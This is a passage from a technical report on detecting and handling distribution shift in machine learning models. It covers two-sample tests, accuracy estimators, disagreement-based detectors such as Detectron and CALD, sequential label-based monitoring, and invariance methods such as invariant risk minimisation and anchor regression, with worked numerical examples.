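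A few target labels can show whether a shift matters. In the X-ray example, which has no noise, one labelled patient for whom the two features disagree is enough. More generally, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the number of labels needed using the complexity of the set of representations. When each representation is a choice of K features out of D, their complexity measure is at most K log D, so going from a thousand candidate features to a million only doubles K log D.

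### What makes the error identifiable again

A structural assumption such as covariate shift or label shift is the easiest remedy because it requires no new labels, but it can be wrong. At the new clinic, someone who wrongly assumed covariate shift would report that the error rate had fallen by 2.25 points when it had risen by 6. Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under pure label shift, the sign's frequency must lie between 30% and 90%, so a fall to 20% would have ruled out pure label shift. A fall to 42% is consistent with both assumptions.

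Even when an assumption is correct, using it may require an impractical amount of data. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions allow a learner to succeed with labelled source samples and unlabelled target samples. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the learner's error can exceed 50% even when the covariate shift assumption holds and the two input distributions are close by a standard measure.

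This does not contradict Garg and colleagues, who assume that the distributions are known exactly. With finite samples, the covariate-shift assumption helps little if most target inputs never appeared in the source sample. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that the total sample needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. It also describes settings in which most of the sample can be unlabelled, so unlabelled target data are provably useful when the assumptions are strong enough.

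With labels from the target, we don't have to guess the type of shift. Labelling 400 randomly chosen patients would give an estimated error rate with a standard error of about two percentage points, small enough to distinguish 17.75% from 26%. To decide only between these two explanations, labelling 50 patients with the sign would work about as well, because 75% of them would be ill under one explanation and 43% under the other. But if neither explanation were right, this smaller sample would not give the correct error rate.

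A joint guarantee for every class requires far more labels. With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the procedure of Han and colleagues needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in all. With fewer, at least one class appears in every list it produces. Even with 79 per class, its lists were 4.4 times as long as those from ordinary calibration on target labels, which lacks the joint guarantee. If some classes are rare, random sampling requires still more labels.

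Knowing how the data arise, such as whether the new clinic selects patients by the sign, can give a reason to choose one assumption over another. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) considers how to estimate causes of death in a community when labels may be available only for a convenient sample, such as hospital deaths. The mix of causes may differ between hospital and community, but people who die of the same cause probably had similar symptoms in both. A small labelled sample is then enough to estimate the confusion matrix for a label-shift correction. The assumption of similar symptoms takes expertise to justify and could fail if, for example, hospital treatment changed the symptoms.

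Partial knowledge of the labels can also help. Suppose a registry shows that 20% of the new clinic's patients are ill. The model diagnoses the illness in 42% of all the clinic's patients, so it must be wrong about at least 22% of them, whatever kind of shift occurred. This rules out an improvement. If we also assume some combination of covariate shift and label shift, the registry figure implies that k is 1/4 and the error rate is 26%.

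### What the theorems leave open

These results show that a method must fail on some possible shifts, but not that such shifts are common in practice. The confidence-threshold estimator that Garg and colleagues propose in the same paper was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on standard benchmarks. Leest and colleagues observe that research on estimating performance without labels has mostly made strong assumptions about where the change originates. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that using an estimator because it did well in experiments means assuming that whatever made it work will hold for future shifts. An estimator's good record is therefore better evidence that it will work at a new hospital resembling the tested ones than that it will work on a new kind of patient.

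Rosenfeld and Garg prefer an assumption simple enough for users to judge. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. Their upper bound on the model's target error is its source error, plus the increase in disagreement from source to target, plus a margin for limited samples. The bound holds if the model's true error increases by no more than this disagreement does.

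The best critic for the clinic, among rules that use only the sign, is "everyone is ill". It disagrees with the model on about 40% of source patients and 58% of target patients, a difference of 18 points, so the bound is 20 + 18 = 38%. The bound is correct under both covariate shift and label shift, but it is too loose to show whether the shift was harmful.

On image benchmarks, the bound held in nearly every test and remained informative even when accuracy fell by up to 70%. However, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that the loss function used to train the critic can miss the greatest disagreement, which could make the bound too low. Their replacement loss function found more disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

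## Tests that look for harmful shifts

A monitor without labels has to rely on signals that usually change when errors increase, such as the appearance of the inputs or the model's confidence. These signals can also change when the error rate does not, so the main difficulty is catching harmful shifts without raising an alarm at every benign one.

### Tests for any change in the inputs

A two-sample test compares a sample of source inputs with a sample of target inputs. It calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 5%, the test reports a shift.

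For a single number, such as a patient's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of source patients and 45% of target patients are under 40, and the gap is smaller at every other age, the test statistic is 0.15. Images and text need other methods, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether inputs from the same sample resemble each other more than they resemble inputs from the other sample. Another option is a domain classifier, which importance weighting also uses to tell source inputs from target inputs. If a classifier trained on half of the data gets 118 of 200 held-out inputs right, where guessing would give about 100, the p-value is about 1%.

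*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many such tests on simulated shifts in handwritten digits and small photographs, including added noise, rotations and missing classes. The most sensitive method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class probability from an ordinary classifier, with a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests. It detected 47% of the shifts when given 50 target images and 79% when given 10,000. A domain classifier detected 11% and 67%, respectively.

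A statistically significant shift may be harmless. With 100,000 inputs from each distribution, a test would almost certainly detect a feature whose frequency had risen from 50% to 51%. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although the split should be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier. A shift in COIL-100, a set of object photographs, was also harmless when the source and target showed the objects from opposite sides.

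To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the inputs.

This is an efficient way to find new kinds of input, but it can mislead about the overall risk. Suppose 2% of the forms that reach a form reader are now phone photographs, and the model misreads half of them. The domain classifier would rank the photographs first, so the labelled sample would suggest an error rate of 50%, although the overall error rate has risen by only about one percentage point. If the correct outputs for familiar inputs have changed instead, the heuristic may miss the harm completely, because those inputs do not look new.

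### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The confidence-threshold estimator of Garg and colleagues, average thresholded confidence (ATC), produces an estimate of accuracy instead of a p-value. It takes three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source data, for example 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of the source inputs exceed, for example 0.7.
3. Report the share of target inputs with confidence above 0.7 as the estimated target accuracy.

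If 75% of target inputs exceed the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The estimate is correct as long as the number of inputs below the threshold equals the number the model gets wrong, even if they are not the same inputs. Like any estimator without labels, ATC would give the same estimate for the earlier clinic under covariate shift and label shift.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of such estimators in this report, *ODP-Bench*, which applied 10 estimators to 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 if the estimator orders the models correctly and −1 if it reverses the order. The table shows results for ATC and two other estimators. "Agreement" uses how often different models give the same label, and COTT compares the model's predicted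 labels in the target with the true labels in the source.

| Target data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Estimators above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 of 10 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 of 10 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 of 10 |
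| Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 of 10 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 of 10 |

Earlier studies mostly tested these methods on artificial corruptions, which turn out to be among the easiest cases. The cases in the last two rows are much harder because the target consists of a group for which a spurious feature points to the wrong answer. Most blond people in the CelebA training data are women, so models often label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues evaluated the estimators separately on each object category in another dataset, where the groups had no strong spurious correlation. Five estimators then had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

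Even a perfect rank correlation would not make an estimator suitable for an alarm, because the correlation would still be 1 if every estimate were 20 points too high. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well an estimator helps choose between models than of how well it detects that one model has become too inaccurate.

### Disagreement tests

Disagreement tests measure how firmly the training data determine a model's answers on new inputs. Suppose a classifier labels a new photograph "cat". If the photograph resembles many cats in the training data, a second model could label it "dog" only by mislabeling those cats too. If it resembles nothing in the training data, the second model can change the label while making almost no extra mistakes on that data. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic uses the same idea to bound the error rate.

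The Detectron, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turns it into an alarm:

1. Take a batch of N unlabelled target inputs and record the deployed model's predictions.
2. Train a copy of the model to be right on the labelled source data and to give different answers from the original on the batch.
3. Remove the inputs on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Use up to five copies.
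4. Record the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagreed.
5. Repeat the procedure on many batches of N held-out source inputs. Raise an alarm if the target batch produced more disagreement than 95% of them.

For each target input, the loss function pushes the copy to spread its probability evenly over every class except the original prediction. Each target input has a weight of 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of target inputs. A batch of 20 therefore has a combined weight of 20/21, slightly less than that of one correct answer on the source data, so accuracy on the source takes priority. Training also stops if accuracy on source validation data falls by more than 5%. Without such limits, the copies would eventually learn to disagree on everything, including ordinary source inputs.

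A more sensitive version averages the predictions of the original and the copies, then tests whether these averages are more uncertain on the target batch than on source data. The table shows how often it detected three real shifts, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%.

| Shift | Detectron, 10 inputs | Best other method, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Best other method, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
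| New photographs of the same kinds of object | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |

The Detectron's largest advantages are on the two medical datasets when only ten inputs are available. All three shifts lowered accuracy considerably, so the results show that the test catches harmful shifts but not that it ignores benign ones. The copies can disagree only in ways their type of model allows, and Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the test may miss harmful shifts for some types of model.

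### CALD

Nguyen and colleagues adapted the approach to prior-fitted networks, the pretrained tabular classifiers in their study. These networks take a table of labelled examples and some new rows, and predict the missing labels without training on the specific task. Retraining whole copies of the network would take too much computation and could make the predictions worse, so their method, Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), adjusts only the decoder, the final part that turns internal features into predictions.

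CALD sets aside some labelled source examples as an "anchor". For 50 training steps, it adjusts the decoder to be right on the anchor and to contradict the network's original predictions on a batch of 128 new inputs. It then records the loss on the anchor, resets the decoder and repeats the procedure with 50 batches of source data. CALD raises an alarm if the anchor loss is unusually low for the new batch compared with the source batches, because the network could then change its answers on the new inputs without getting worse on the anchor.

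The reason is visible in a single training step. Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss, g_e the gradient of the loss that rewards disagreement, and η the step size. The change in the anchor loss is approximately

−η‖g_a‖² − η⟨g_a, g_e⟩

If η = 0.01 and ‖g_a‖² = 1, training on the anchor alone would lower the anchor loss by 0.01 per step. On familiar inputs, the two gradients point in largely opposite directions. If their inner product ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ is −0.8, the anchor loss falls by only 0.002. On unfamiliar inputs, the inner product is close to zero, so the anchor loss falls by nearly the full amount.

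Nguyen and colleagues prove that this gap must appear when the shift is large enough, but none of the ten datasets they checked met the theorem's condition. The difference between the inner products was still in the predicted direction on nine of the ten, so the mechanism seems to operate even in cases the proof doesn't cover.

#### Results on harmful and benign shifts

The evaluation compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets, using two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table shows how often each method responded correctly, by raising an alarm for a harmful shift or no alarm for a benign one. KNN uses the distance to the nearest source examples, and "Confidence" uses the network's highest class probability.

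| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | MMD | KNN | Confidence | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | | | | | | |
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 0% | 0% | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 66% | 78% | 78% | 92% | 87% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 0% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 76% |
| Folktables Income | −3.1 | 0% | 23% | 53% | 98% | 42% |
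| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 54% | 0% | 63% | 27% | 97% |
| **Harmful** | | | | | | |
| CivilComments | −7.4 | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 100% | 95% | 97% | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 68% | 10% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| UCI Heart | −15.6 | 100% | 99% | 74% | 71% | 71% |
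| PACS | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MMD and KNN catch most of the harmful shifts, but they also raise alarms for most of the benign ones. CALD has a TabICL version and a TabPFN version. With the better version chosen for each dataset, it catches at least 99% of harmful shifts on six of the seven harmful datasets and raises no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the seven benign ones. But someone who does not know whether a shift is harmful cannot choose this way. The TabICL version alone reaches the 92% level on two benign datasets. The TabPFN version reaches it on three, but misses most of the harmful shifts in Camelyon17 and Waterbirds.

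The simple confidence check comes closer to matching CALD than MMD or KNN does. On average across the harmful datasets, the confidence check and the TabICL version of CALD both catch about 95% of shifts. On the benign datasets, CALD raises no alarm 57% of the time, compared with 45% for the confidence check. This difference comes entirely from Adult Income, where accuracy rose. On the other six benign datasets, CALD averages 50% and the confidence check 52%.

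Both versions of CALD fail on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission. The Bank Marketing result depends heavily on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 4 points instead of 4.8, the frequent alarms on Bank Marketing would be correct, and the TabICL version's lack of alarms on CelebA would be a failure. Diabetes Readmission is a clearer mistake, because both versions raised an alarm at least 92% of the time even though accuracy improved.

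Such mistakes are hard to avoid because accuracy depends only on changes in the mistake region, while CALD responds to changes anywhere in the inputs. In a simulation, Nguyen and colleagues moved the inputs along the boundary between two classes, which did not affect accuracy. A move of 0.7 standard deviations rarely set off CALD, but moves of 2.1 or more set it off.

CALD has a proven limit on its false alarm rate when there is no shift. With a 5% test and 50 calibration batches, the limit is 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. The guarantee does not cover the results in the table, because the researchers chose the learning rates using known shifted data, though a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection performance. The guarantee also does not limit how often CALD raises an alarm for a benign shift.

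### Monitoring with labels

Labels make it possible to measure harm directly, even if they arrive late or cover only some of the cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas start by calculating an upper bound U_S on the source risk from labelled source data. As labels from the target arrive, they update a lower bound L_T on the target risk and raise an alarm when

L_T > U_S + ε

where ε is the tolerance. Suppose a model made errors on 10% of 1,000 source cases and the margin for sampling error is 2.5 points, so that U_S is 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the target error rate passes 17.5%. The method works for any kind of shift and requires only that the loss has a known maximum and that the cases are independent.

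#### The problem with checking repeatedly

An ordinary 95% confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size chosen in advance. Each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. With 20 separate batches, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If each check adds new data to the old, the results are correlated and the probability grows more slowly. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, repeated checks of a bound with a nominal 10% error rate soon produced false alarms in more than 10% of runs.

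Dividing the allowed error probability among the checks restores the guarantee, but it makes harmful shifts harder to detect. If each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the tenth gets less than a thousandth of the total. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use confidence sequences, bounds that hold with a chosen probability at every sample size at once.

One way to construct such a bound is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 15%. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Each error multiplies the money by 1.85, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.85. If the error rate is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. A theorem of probability implies that the chance of *ever* reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A monitor can therefore check after every label and raise an alarm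 at 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over its whole life. If the true error rate is 30%, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 42 labels.

This kind of bound assumes that the risk stays constant after deployment. When the risk may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound on the average risk since deployment began. That average can rise slowly when a problem starts late. If a model has a 10% error rate for its first 1,000 cases and 30% from then on, the average does not pass 15% until about 333 cases after the change. A monitor that has to respond quickly would need to restart the average regularly or use only recent cases.

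In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a small image classifier on digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag line or moved slightly. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although it seems the least serious change to a person. In another experiment, the model listed several possible labels for each photograph, and the monitor tracked how often the list included the right one. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog in the photographs consistently did harm, and fog mattered less when the lists were longer.

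### How many labels are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple label budget. Suppose we label n randomly chosen target cases and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is no more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

above the measured risk. Zhang and colleagues use this margin as an example of how to bound the source risk. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and solving for n gives:

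| Margin | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 600 |
| 3 points | about 1,700 |
| 2 points | about 3,700 |
| 1 point | about 15,000 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many labels. The number required does not depend on how many input features there are. Bounding the difference in both directions would take about 740 labels for the first row and about 18,400 for the last.

These figures allow for the worst case, an error rate near 50%, where measurements are noisiest. If the true error rate is about 5%, a standard approximation gives a margin of one percentage point with roughly 1,300 labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds adapting to the observed variance were much tighter than Hoeffding's and allowed earlier alarms.

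Detecting a change usually takes more labels than measuring one error rate, because both the source and target error rates are uncertain. Suppose the error rate has risen by 10 points and the tolerance is 5. The margins of error on the two estimates must add up to less than the remaining 5 points. If each estimate has a margin of about 2.5 points and a 2.5% chance of missing by more than that, for a total error allowance of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3,000 labels from both the source and the target.

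The labelled cases must also be a random sample of all the cases the model handles. Using only user complaints, or only the cases that a domain classifier rates as most unusual, would bias the estimated error rate, however many cases were labelled. A sample large enough to estimate average error may also be far too small to reveal rare but severe failures.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

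When labels are expensive, another model can estimate the missing ones. Prediction-powered monitoring, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a small labelled sample to correct that model's mistakes:

estimated risk = estimated loss on unlabelled cases + (true loss − estimated loss) on labelled cases

Suppose an AI judge finds errors in 18% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. On another 100 answers that people have also checked, the judge finds errors in 16% and the people in 20%. The judge's rate is 4 percentage points too low on the checked answers, so the corrected estimate is 18 + 4 = 22%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as both groups of answers are random samples from the same source.

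A good judge makes the estimate more precise. The 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 4 points. If the judge and the people disagree on 8 of the 100 answers, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, roughly what 170 human labels alone would give.

A poor judge can make the estimate noisier than one based on the human labels alone, so the method multiplies both of the judge's terms by a factor that depends on how closely the judge's past estimates followed the true losses. If they were unrelated, the factor is zero and the method uses only the human labels. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the monitor sets this factor from earlier data.

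In the experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. The table shows when the average risk since deployment passed the limit and when each monitor raised an alarm.

| Task | Risk passes limit | Alarm with labels and predictions | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy photographs | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Harder questions for a language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

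The predictions shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and about 12% in the second. Better judges shortened it more. In the language-model task, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with a small open model. A monitor without labels did not raise an alarm during the photograph experiment. These results used a total false-alarm allowance of 25%, and a stricter one would delay every alarm.

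### Estimated errors instead of labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) keeps the sequential test but replaces the true errors with estimates. A second model, trained on labelled source data, predicts the size of the first model's error on each input. These predictions are often inaccurate, so the method uses them only to separate inputs with high errors from the rest. It uses source data to set a cut-off on the predicted error so that at most 20% of flagged inputs are false flags, then monitors the share of new inputs above the cut-off.

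Suppose the error model flags 10% of source cases. Correctly flagged cases, which really have high errors, make up 8% of all source cases, and false flags make up the other 2%. In deployment, the model flags 20% of cases. The method subtracts the same 2% and concludes that at least 18% of cases now have high errors, before allowing for sampling error. This is valid only if false flags have not become more common. If they now make up 12% of all cases, correctly flagged cases still make up 8%, and the alarm is false.

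A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and report an improvement when the error rate has risen. In the clinic example, the model made more errors on patients with the sign, so an error model would predict fewer errors when the sign became rarer. It would do so even under label shift, when the true error rate rose.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on census data, using a model from each state to predict incomes in other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came 427 cases after the shift. A version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

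On more than 7,000 artificial shifts, the cut-off method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The version that used the average detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. This comparison favours the cut-off method, because a shift counted as harmful if the method being tested would have raised an alarm with the true errors. By this standard, 41% of the shifts were harmful for the cut-off method and 17% for the other one, so an alarm raised at random was more likely to be correct for the cut-off method.

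### Monitoring particular kinds of harm

A monitor can also focus on the errors that matter most for a particular use. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for moderating toxic comments. It tracks changes in the text as a whole, in attacks on people's identity, in the model's uncertainty, in how toxic the model rates the comments, and in the share of comments that are toxic but missed. If any of these measures passes its threshold, the system updates the model.

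In one experiment, the model learned from older online comments and then moderated comments from 2017. In the other, it learned from one collection of toxic comments and then moderated DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to be difficult for AI models.

| Measure | Threshold | Newer comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Rise in rate of identity attacks | 0.005 | **0.033** | Not available |
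| Rise in model uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.007 | **0.219** |
| Rise in average toxicity score | 0.03 | −0.001 | **0.141** |
| Rise in share of missed toxic comments | 0.005 | **0.012** | **0.131** |

Bold figures are above the threshold. On the newer comments, the text as a whole and the model's scores changed little, but identity attacks became more common and the model missed more toxic comments. A monitor that used only the text or the model's confidence would not have raised an alarm.

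The two measures that did raise an alarm depended on human labels. Xin and colleagues suggest that delayed reviews or weaker signals could replace these labels in live use, but did not test this. They also chose the thresholds as operating settings and did not report a false-alarm rate. With a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.30, the text measure would have caught the DynaHate shift too. Combining many measures also makes false alarms more likely. The full system has seven triggers, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 30%.

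After an alarm, the system retrains the model on 800 recent examples, mostly ones the model misclassified or that were hard to classify. The share of toxic comments the model caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on the newer comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Training on 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless comments, gave shares of 85.0% and 81.7%.

The update improved the model's results on DynaHate, but it also made the model wrongly flag more harmless comments. The reported accuracy and detection rates imply that the share wrongly flagged rose from about 63% to about 71%, an increase that the main figures don't show. Some of the improvement may come from a new decision threshold, because the researchers set the original model's threshold on source data and the updated model's on data similar to the target data.

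## How invariance methods separate relevant from irrelevant shifts

Developers use invariance methods during training, whereas the detectors described so far check for signs that a shift has harmed a deployed model. An environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one year. If the relation between some features and the output is the same in every environment, developers can build a model on those features alone. A change confined to the other features then cannot alter the model's predictions.

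To find such features, developers need environments that differ. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other. The difference is a clue that the link between cows and grass depends on where people took the photographs. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the photographs removes this clue.

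The features whose relation to the output is stable are often its causes. For example, a drug may have roughly the same effect in two countries whose doctors give it to very different patients. Thams (2022) points out in *Causality and Distribution Shift* that the greater stability of causal relations is an assumption, though an appealing one.

### A cause and an effect of the same outcome

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with two features, one of which causes Y while the other is an effect of Y:

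X₁ = noise with variance s

Y = X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The value of s differs between environments. In a regression of Y on X₁ alone, the best coefficient is always 1. In a regression on X₂ alone, it is the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂, which is 2s/(2s + 1).

| Features in the regression | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
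| X₂ alone | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both: coefficient on X₁ | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Both: coefficient on X₂ | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Ordinary training would still favour X₂. When s is 10, the mean squared error is 10 with X₁ alone, 0.95 with X₂ alone and 0.91 with both, because X₂ is a nearly exact copy of Y. If X₂ starts to read c units too high, the error with both features rises to 0.91 + 0.83c², while the error with X₁ alone stays at 10. The model with both features is therefore better as long as c is below about 3.3. Arjovsky and colleagues allow X₂ to change without limit, so only the rule "predict X₁" has a finite worst-case error.

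A changing coefficient suggests that a shift may be harmful but does not prove it. Suppose a developer fits the model with X₂ alone where s is 10 and uses it where s is 1. The best coefficient drops from 0.95 to 0.67, yet the fitted model's error also falls, from 0.95 to 0.91.

### Searching for stable features

With a modest number of features, developers can test every combination. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, call this method invariant causal prediction:

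1. For each subset of the features, including the empty one, fit a regression of Y on that subset.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment, and reject the subset if they are not.
3. Report only the features that appear in every subset that passed.

For example, the noise in Y might have variance 1 in each of two environments. In the second, X₁ is 2 units higher on average than in the first, and X₂ also reads 3 units too high.

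| Subset | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No features | Rejected | The average of Y rises by 2 |
| X₁ | Passes | The relation is the same |
| X₂ | Rejected | Y is 1.3 lower on average for the same X₂ |
| X₁ and X₂ | Rejected | Y is 1.5 lower on average for the same X₁ and X₂ |

Only X₁ appears in every passing subset. If the distribution of X₁ had not shifted, the distribution of Y would have been the same in both environments, so the empty subset would have passed too. The method would then have returned no features, because the empty subset contains none. It also returns no features when there is only one environment.

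This caution limits how often the method reports a false cause. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a stable subset, the true set of causes passes with at least 95% probability. When it passes, step 3 removes every feature outside it. The chance of reporting a false cause is therefore at most 5%, however many subsets there are.

The guarantee requires that nothing except the listed causes changes Y. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in Y also changes. Between s = 10 and s = 20, the variance of the errors in predicting Y from X₁ doubles, so the method should reject X₁. With about 100 examples from each environment, a test would usually detect this doubling but not the small change in the coefficient on X₂, so the method could easily report X₂, the effect, instead of X₁, the cause. The number of subsets is also an obstacle, since 30 features have about a billion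 subsets and a photograph has many thousands of pixels.

Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, learns features instead of selecting them. It looks for a representation of the input such that one classifier on top of it is the best possible in every environment. Among such representations, it chooses the one with the lowest total error.

Checking the constraint exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each environment again and again during training. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures whether a small change in w would reduce the error in any environment:

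minimise Σ R_e(Φ) + λ Σ [slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]²

Both sums run over the environments e, and R_e is the risk in environment e. A slope of zero means rescaling the output would not lower the risk. λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

For a linear model aX₁ + bX₂ in the example above, the slope is zero when

s(a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) = b²

The left side depends on s and the right side does not, so the equation can hold for both s = 10 and s = 20 only if both sides are zero. Then b must be 0 and a must be 0 or 1. The model with a = 0 always predicts zero, which is stable but useless. The error term rules it out, leaving the model with a = 1, whose prediction is X₁.

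This argument assumes the penalty is strong enough. For the model 0.97X₂, which fits the pooled data best among models that use only X₂, the errors in the two environments add up to 1.9 and the penalty is 0.78λ. For X₁, the errors add up to 30 and the penalty is zero. The method can therefore choose X₁ only if λ is above about 36.

### A compromise for shifts of limited size

Protection against unlimited changes is expensive if the actual changes are small. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, let the developer choose how large a shift to prepare for. Their method needs an "anchor" A, a variable that causes differences within the training data and that no other variable in the model affects, such as the location or the batch of an experiment. It splits the model's error into the part that A can predict and the remainder, and then minimises

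average squared remainder + γ × average squared part predictable from A

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least-squares regression. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between locations or batches.

In one of their examples, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability and H is a hidden variable that affects both the input and the output:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and the noise terms all have variance 1. The causal coefficient on X is 1, but X also carries information about H, so a higher coefficient predicts better when nothing changes. The best coefficient for a given γ is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the mean squared error when X is shifted by t units in place of A.

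| γ | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Very large (causal) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models of this kind, each γ gives the lowest possible worst-case error for shifts up to a certain size. Here that size is √γ, so γ = 5 is best for someone who expects shifts of up to 2.24 units. The causal coefficient is better only for shifts above about 3.5 units.

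The guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If the hidden variable H, rather than X, shifts by t, the error is 5 + 4t² with the causal coefficient and 3.2 + 1.8t² with ordinary regression, so the causal model is worse at every t. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally, for shifts in unrecorded causes of Y, and warns that a model restricted to invariant relations may also lose useful information.

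### Sorting a shift with learned features

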